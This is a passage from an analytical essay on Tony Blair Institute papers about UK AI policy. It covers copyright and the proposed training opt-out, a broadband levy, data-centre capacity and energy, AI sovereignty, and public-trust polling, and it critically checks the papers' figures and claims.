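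Two further measures could catch such a company. Attribution tools look for signs of particular works in a model, and a rights holder could use a statistically significant result to start a lawsuit. Regulators could also inspect a developer's code and databases in private, much as the auditors in Mökander's earlier work would inspect its procedures. Inspection is the strongest proposal, but the paper includes it in a flexible mix of measures and says it may not suit governments without the staff to read hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Shortly before, the Tony Blair Institute's *Ensuring a whole of government approach to delivering UK AI opportunities* had warned that severe data-access requirements could drive frontier developers out of Britain.

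For film and television archives, the paper proposes a one-off exception that would let major rights holders license the past 75 years of content for AI training without the consent of everyone who holds a share of the rights. The paper argues that without the exception, nobody could clear the rights and the archives would go unused. Music Business Worldwide saw it as a potential government override of established rights. A performer in an old programme would have less control than a creator who could opt out.

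### Who would pay

TBI also wanted a Centre for AI and Creative Industries to train artists, build openly licensed models and bring the two industries together. Newton-Rex said "no one has asked for" it, but a group of academics and professionals had asked for one in 2020, with supporting research from Grierson's own institute.

*Outdated copyright laws won't support creative sector in age of AI*, the Tony Blair Institute's press release for the paper, says that money for the centre and for arts bodies would come "via the tech sector". The paper proposes a levy on broadband and mobile bills, and notes that consumers would pay it and that it would not directly affect technology companies. The press release is therefore misleading, unless "the tech sector" includes broadband providers.

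The calculation assumes 116.1 million mobile subscriptions at £20 a month and 28.5 million broadband subscriptions at £50. That comes to about £45bn a year, so a levy of 0.44 per cent would raise roughly £200m. Someone with one subscription of each kind would pay 31p a month, and a household with broadband and four phones would pay 57p. The mobile figure includes smart meters and other machines, whose connections are unlikely to cost £20 a month, so the levy would probably raise less. The authors say that "hundreds of millions of pounds" would remain after funding the centre, which is impossible if the total is £200m.

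TBI considered taxing AI companies, but feared that this would deter investors and provoke the United States. It proposed charging households instead, which was bound to attract suspicion because TBI has received large donations from Oracle's founder. The paper concedes that a consumer tax for artists risks being regressive, and suggests exempting cheap broadband packages for people on low incomes. Newton-Rex objected that the money would not even go to creators. This is too strong, since the money would fund the centre first, but creators would receive what was left through arts bodies or, preferably, the societies that distribute royalties.

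The payments also had a legal purpose. International treaties allow copyright exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner. Britain had already lost an exception for private copying after introducing it without compensation, and TBI feared that it would lose the text and data mining (TDM) exception too. But the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, forbids making protection depend on formalities, and a levy would not remove the risk that an opt-out counts as one.

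### Creators, Cambridge and the courts

Creators objected most to having to opt their work out of training. Developers already need a licence to copy works for commercial training in Britain, so Newton-Rex argued that an opt-out would reduce rights holders' control, because some would inevitably miss the chance to use it. In the consultation, UK Music said that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". The Creators' Rights Alliance called opting out large volumes of work "impossible" for individuals. Musicians including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox released a silent album in protest. The novelist Jonathan Coe complained that the people who wrote the TBI paper all came from science and technology, with "not one artist or creator among them".

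In February 2025, before TBI published, Cambridge researchers opposed the opt-out in *AI, Copyright, and Productivity in the Creative Industries* (Glenster, Hampton and colleagues, 2025). One of them, Gina Neff, had contributed to TBI's paper on the AI bill. They concluded that unregulated generative AI would not guarantee growth and that the opt-out would hurt people at the start of their careers most, according to the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's summary, *AI, copyright and the UK's creative industries* (2025). ai@cam's *AI, copyright and productivity in the creative industries* reports that they urged the government not to create any TDM exception without a robust economic analysis of its effect on the creative industries. TBI's main evidence on that effect was that America, Japan, South Korea and Israel permit training and still have thriving creative sectors. This shows that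 the two can coexist, but gives little indication of what artists there have lost or will lose.

Getty Images, a photo library, tested the law on imported models when it sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty withdrew its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It continued with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in infringing copies. The High Court rejected that claim in November 2025. It held that a model could in principle be an infringing copy even if it was trained abroad, but that Stable Diffusion did not contain Getty's photographs.

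The outcome supports TBI's point that developers can avoid British copyright law by training elsewhere, at least for now. Getty obtained permission to appeal, arguing that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. If Getty wins, existing law could apply to many foreign models without a new statute. The appeal will not decide whether training in Britain infringes copyright, because Getty dropped that claim.

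### The government drops the opt-out

Peers and MPs fought over AI and copyright during the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*, the two Houses compromised by requiring the government to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026.

The UK government received 11,520 responses to its consultation. Only 3 per cent supported the opt-out, while 81 per cent wanted licences in all cases and 10 per cent preferred the existing law. Many respondents used template letters from campaigns, so the percentages reflect both what people thought and how well the creative industries organised. The government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out exception. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that it "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's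 *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*.

Several developers of large models had also opposed the opt-out, because the owners of the most valuable works would use it if it were easy and reliable, and developers would still need licences. TBI's registries and checks would have strengthened this objection, since the better they worked, the less the exception would have offered the companies it was meant to attract. If opting out were difficult, developers would get the works largely because people like Mara could not manage the process.

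The government accepted some of TBI's smaller points. It proposed to end copyright protection for works that a computer generates without a human author. TBI had argued that ending this protection would discourage a company like Spotify from replacing musicians with generated music, since anyone could copy the result. The government also began to consider a narrower exception for science and research, which would not let anyone train a model to produce competing songs or pictures. This could address TBI's complaint that the 2014 exception was of little use to the NHS, which often works with commercial suppliers. But the government said it needed more evidence before changing the law.

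## Compute and public trust: the case for adopting AI rather than building frontier models

The Tony Blair Institute acknowledged in its copyright paper that Britain was short of computing power, and based a strategy on this in two later papers in 2025. Mökander told the press in September that Britain had little chance of competing with the United States and China in developing AI, so its best hope was to lead the world in adopting it, as Computing reported in *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. One paper covers the data centres that adoption would require, and the other covers whether the public trusts AI enough to use it.

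The Tony Blair Institute published *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025), its paper on data centres, on 29 July. Sifted's *UK needs ‘urgent’ AI overhaul to compete, Blair Institute warns* (2025) and UKTN's *Urgent overhaul of UK AI infrastructure needed, report warns* (2025) name Keegan McBride, not Mökander, as the author. McBride, by then a senior policy adviser at TBI, had co-written the AI bill paper with Mökander.

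### Three options for compute

In 2025 Britain had about 1.8GW of data-centre capacity, roughly 3 per cent of the world's, and much of it was poorly suited to AI. The paper sets out three ways forward.

| | Slow rollout | Accelerated diversification | "Shoot for the moon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Whatever industry chooses to build | 3–5GW within a decade, from about ten data centres of 300MW to 1GW | 15–30GW within five years |
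| Public money | None beyond current plans | Minimal | More than £40bn |
| Purpose | Buy compute abroad when it is cheaper | Run AI across the economy | Train frontier models |

TBI prefers accelerated diversification, under which Britain would have 3 to 5GW of data-centre capacity within a decade. Goldman Sachs expects the world to have about 122GW by the end of 2030, and McKinsey expects just over 150GW. If Britain had 5GW by then, its share would be 3.3 to 4.1 per cent, the same as now or slightly higher. With 3GW, it would be 2.0 to 2.5 per cent. If Britain took the full decade, either amount would be a smaller share, because other countries will have built more.

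The paper warns that Britain's share could otherwise fall below 1 per cent. But on the same forecasts, Britain's existing 1.8GW alone would still be 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of the total, so the warning makes sense only for capacity designed for AI.

The £40bn price of the largest option looks too low. TBI cites an estimate that a future $1tn cluster might need up to 100GW, or $10bn per gigawatt. At that rate, 15GW would cost $150bn and 30GW would cost $300bn, so £40bn could only be the state's contribution to a mostly private programme. TBI rejects the option for lack of money, land and power, and the higher cost strengthens its case.

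Accelerated diversification is also smaller and slower than the government's own target of 6GW of AI-ready capacity by 2030. If the 3–5GW is all new, as the figure of ten data centres suggests, adding the existing 1.8GW brings the total to 4.8–6.8GW, which is closer to the target. But that total would include many older data centres, and the deadline would still be the mid-2030s. The paper criticises the government for being on course to miss its target, but the option it recommends could also miss that target.

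### Why build in Britain

A country that only wants to use AI could rent compute abroad. TBI gives four reasons for having a good deal of it at home:

- Some data, such as health records or information about nuclear power, is too sensitive to send abroad.
- Services that depend on AI must keep running even if an ally that is short of compute puts its own users first.
- Britain will have less influence over international AI rules without compute of its own.
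- AI as capable as a skilled adult at most mental tasks might arrive within five years, and Britain would need somewhere to run it safely.

Continuity is the best of these arguments, but domestic data centres protect only against a shortage of computing capacity. In 2026 the American government temporarily limited access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). Spare capacity in Britain is little help to a customer who cannot get the model. Keeping sensitive data in Britain is also incomplete protection, since Mökander had told the Lords that the American government may have rights of access to data held there. The argument about influence is weaker, because AISI, which Chatham House credits with international standing "that capital cannot buy", became respected while Britain had little compute.

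### Power and planning

The Tony Blair Institute gives most space to energy because electricity makes up 40 to 70 per cent of a data centre's running costs, British industrial electricity prices were four times American ones, and projects totalling 771GW were waiting to connect to the grid. It says the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that plans the grid, had allowed only for data centres already in the pipeline in 2024. It proposes a team of AI specialists inside NESO, priority for data centres in the connection queue, and a series of large nuclear power stations as well as small modular reactors.

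New nuclear power would take five to ten years, too long for the 2030 target. In the meantime, TBI suggests building data centres beside gas plants that already have a grid connection, and adding wind, solar and batteries there. It opposes a new fleet of gas power stations because their owners would have a reason to run them for decades.

Another proposal, "Firm-Flex", would connect a data centre sooner if its operator accepted predictable cuts in supply. If the grid guaranteed power for 95 per cent of the year, the operator would have to cover up to 438 hours, about 18 days, with batteries or fuel cells, or by postponing work. The proposal therefore suits training runs and overnight data processing, which can wait, better than the urgent work TBI also wants to serve, such as a hospital's diagnostic system.

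TBI wanted ministers to promise to take over planning decisions on any data centre above a certain level of investment, which would assure developers of permission "even if the local council is against it". Councils would keep part of the business rates, a tax on commercial property, as an incentive to cooperate. TBI's proposals went furthest in the AI Growth Zones, which the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan had created for fast construction. The technology secretary would choose the zones, and choosing a zone would also grant it planning consent. Judicial review would be limited, and decisions would take eight months. The paper mentions the local council's agreement only as a possible addition, to reduce political backlash.

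TBI acknowledges that the zones will not create many jobs or drive regional growth, because a small data centre employs as few as 20 or 30 people and a large one about 200. It also warns against using the zones as "a label for projects that would happen anyway". It proposes a delivery group, modelled on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, that would report to the prime minister and prevent delays in departments.

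### What Britain had by late 2026

UK data centre capacity has barely grown. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing of 23 November (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), put it at about 2GW. Reaching 6GW by the end of 2030 would mean adding 1GW a year.

Policy moved faster, and largely in the direction TBI wanted. The government designated five Growth Zones, whose data centres get quicker grid connections and cheaper power. English councils must now give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres, and developers can ask for a minister to decide instead of the council. But the national policy statement that TBI wanted by the end of 2025 was still a draft.

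Developers had also won some large approvals. In March 2026 a 176-hectare campus at Elsham in North Lincolnshire, the largest AI data-centre site in the country, got permission, according to the Royal Geographical Society. In July Tritax Big Box REIT announced consent for a site in Slough in *Planning consent secured for 107MW data centre*. On 4 December the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government published a direction under section 35 of the Planning Act, which ministers use to bring a project into the national planning system, in *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026). The UK government's *Britain powers ahead on AI with billions of pounds of new investment* reported more than £6bn of commitments in one week in June, including £2bn from the chipmaker AMD.

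Such announcements can mislead. In September 2025 the government said that a Growth Zone in the North East would attract up to £20bn. According to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption learned under freedom of information law that the figure was DSIT's estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and that nobody had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission, and no more were planned. EuropeanPowell, a blogger, advised on Spotlight's report and is not neutral about it, but the dates alone suggest the relabelling that TBI had warned about.

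Energy remains a serious objection. According to Clark and colleagues, data centres use about 2.5 per cent of British electricity, and their consumption should quadruple by 2030, to about a tenth of what the whole country uses now. TBI's paper gives a higher figure, equating 6GW of data-centre capacity with about a quarter of the electricity Britain will generate in 2030. At least part of the difference arises because TBI's comparison is based on data centres running near full power all year (6GW × 8,760 hours is about 53 terawatt-hours), which they do not.

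Opposition is also growing among people who live near new data centres, as Carbonez (2026) reports in *Britain’s Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance*. In October the government published a Data Centre Covenant, which offers faster grid connections to "strategic" projects that meet environmental standards and invest in local skills. The covenant is voluntary, although Collins (2026), in *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*, wrote that the government was considering compulsion. It lets "exceptionally strategic" data centres run on gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection, a temporary measure similar to the one TBI proposed. The growth minister has ruled out a slowdown in construction, calling data centres "essential infrastructure", as Chen (2026) reported in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*.

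### Depending on American companies

More data centres would not make Britain independent, because American cloud companies build many of the largest ones and American laboratories train most of the models. Wide adoption of AI would also benefit Oracle, the cloud company whose founder has donated heavily to TBI. In October, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge argued that a state must control data and infrastructure to audit the AI it uses. AISI evaluates frontier models, but outsiders can examine the hundreds of systems in hospitals, welfare offices and councils only if the suppliers agree. In November, the Bennett School warned in a brief (2025) that British investment was leading to "managed dependence" on foreign AI.

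Two months later, the Tony Blair Institute made a very similar recommendation in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), which argues that no country can be fully sovereign in AI and that most should manage their dependence deliberately. The Institute's press release, *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026), lists Mökander as one of the paper's five authors, with Hilda Barasa, PeiChin Tay, McBride and Alexander Iosad.

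The paper's evidence is that compute is concentrated in a few countries. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent, and only 32 countries have data centres built for AI. TBI's *State of Compute Access 2024* had already found that America had more data-centre capacity than all other countries except China combined. Sifted compared America's 75 per cent with Britain's 3 per cent, but the American figure covers AI supercomputers and the British one covers data centres of every kind.

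Mökander and his co-authors propose that governments decide, for each part of an AI system, whether to control it, steer it or depend on others. A British hospital that uses an American model to summarise patients' notes might control the records by keeping them in a British data centre under British law, steer the supplier with a contract that lets outside auditors test the product, and depend on the American company for the model. The paper distinguishes negotiated dependence, such as Brazil's joint research laboratories with China, from buying a finished system that nobody in the country can inspect or change. It also recommends open-weight models, such as France's Mistral, which anyone can download, run and adapt, and which a foreign government cannot switch off once a hospital has a copy.

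The framework makes the choices clear but does not settle how much control is enough. The steering option most needs testing, because TBI concedes that it risks being "symbolic" where a state cannot enforce rules or shape demand. Britain's large public sector gives it buying power, but it has no frontier-AI law. The 2026 paper also treats domestic compute as less urgent than McBride's did. In July 2025 TBI called this a "now-or-never moment" for building; by January 2026 it said the need for domestic capacity was real but "often overstated".

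Chatham House is more sceptical of Washington but has much the same target. It wants Britain to have enough compute for critical inference (running models rather than training them), with any surplus going to start-ups, universities and projects shared with other middle powers. In September 2025, Mökander said that a new technology deal with the United States gave Britain "the perfect window" to lead in applying AI. By July 2026 that deal, which had promised £150bn of investment, was reportedly on hold.

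### What people in Britain think

Compute is of little use if people will not use what runs on it. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), published on 22 September, examines whether they will. Mökander is listed first of its eight authors in Margetts and Mökander (2025), *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. The others include Helen Margetts, who also co-authored the AI bill paper, and two researchers from the polling company Ipsos.

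Ipsos surveyed 3,727 adults between 30 May and 4 June 2025. It recruits its panel by writing to random addresses and lends a tablet to people without internet access. An ordinary online panel would miss these people, who are the least likely to use AI.

In Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI*, 39 per cent of respondents saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity. Forty-five per cent saw it as a risk to society and 59 per cent as a risk to national security. Asked what kept them from using generative AI, 38 per cent named a lack of trust in its content, 32 per cent privacy and 28 per cent ethics. Opinions varied greatly depending on how AI was used. In an earlier Ipsos survey, 66 per cent were comfortable with AI that analyses traffic to shorten journeys, compared with 10 per cent for AI that targets political advertising.

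The most quoted result is that, among people in work, 26 per cent of those who used generative AI in their jobs every week saw it as a risk to society, against 56 per cent of those who had not used it in the past year. The Tony Blair Institute's press release, *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025), omits that these figures cover only people in work. It also states in one place that nearly half of adults had not used generative AI in the past year, as the paper does, and in another that more than half had not.

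### What the regression can show

Users differ from non-users in other ways, such as age and income. TBI therefore ran a linear regression, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the chance that someone sees AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for society, with the others held constant. In simplified form:

chance = baseline + 0.20 (weekly user) − 0.13 (distrusts AI content) − 0.06 (woman) + 0.05 (graduate) + terms for age, income, occupation and ethnicity

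The paper describes the first result as "20 per cent more likely", but in a model like this the figure should mean 20 percentage points. If 30 per cent of less frequent users saw an opportunity, the model would predict 50 per cent for otherwise similar weekly users, not 36 per cent.

The regression cannot show that using AI creates trust. Ipsos asked about use and opinion at the same time, so optimism may have led people to try AI. Something TBI did not measure, such as curiosity about technology or an employer who provides good tools and training, may also have led people both to use AI and to trust it. A fair test would offer AI training to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare trust between the two halves some months later.

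Mökander and his co-authors call the relationship between AI use and trust "potentially circular", and they say in a note on limitations that the results are not evidence about the effect of any policy. Yet elsewhere they say that the survey data "underscore the importance of direct experience", and use this to argue for public events where people can see AI at work. But surveys they cite from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that concern about AI rose between 2022 and 2024, even as its use spread.

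### Building trust

The Tony Blair Institute recommends that ministers talk about uses of AI that people care about, such as faster medical appointments, rather than data-centre capacity. It says departments should test AI in real services and publish the results. It also wants the government to strengthen existing regulators, fund training for people of all backgrounds, and introduce the public to AI through open days, televised lectures and a national centre.

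Testing is the best of these proposals, because it could reveal that a system does not deserve trust. TBI would compare each system with the service it replaces, including that service's mistakes, and measure what happens to patients or claimants as well as technical accuracy. But TBI's advice on communication undermines this. Each public AI project would come with a description of how the service would run without AI, "emphasising" the higher costs and worse outcomes, although an honest trial might find neither. TBI also suggests celebrating Babylon Health, a digital health company, as a British success, although it had already collapsed in 2023.

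Regulation has the most direct public support. More than 70 per cent of people told the Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes that stricter laws would make them more comfortable with AI. TBI repeats its 2024 advice on regulators' funding and AI audits, but still opposes an all-encompassing AI bill.

Newer polling suggests that ministers have not won people over. In May 2026 King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, six in ten thought it would destroy more jobs than it created, and one in five expected civil unrest. The questions differ from TBI's, so the figures do not measure a change. They show a worry that TBI's poll could hardly detect, because its question about jobs covered only the next 12 months. Fewer than 2 per cent of TBI's respondents expected to lose their own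 job to AI in that time.

TBI's two papers of 2025 also give conflicting advice about consent. In September Mökander and his co-authors wanted people to "feel empowered to influence how AI is developed and deployed". In July TBI had wanted ministers to overrule councils on data centres and had wanted courts to hear fewer challenges. It had also suggested choosing Growth Zones through "conversations with the industry". Businesses made up 79.3 per cent of the organisations at ministers' meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026, according to the Spotlight on Corruption research that EuropeanPowell describes.
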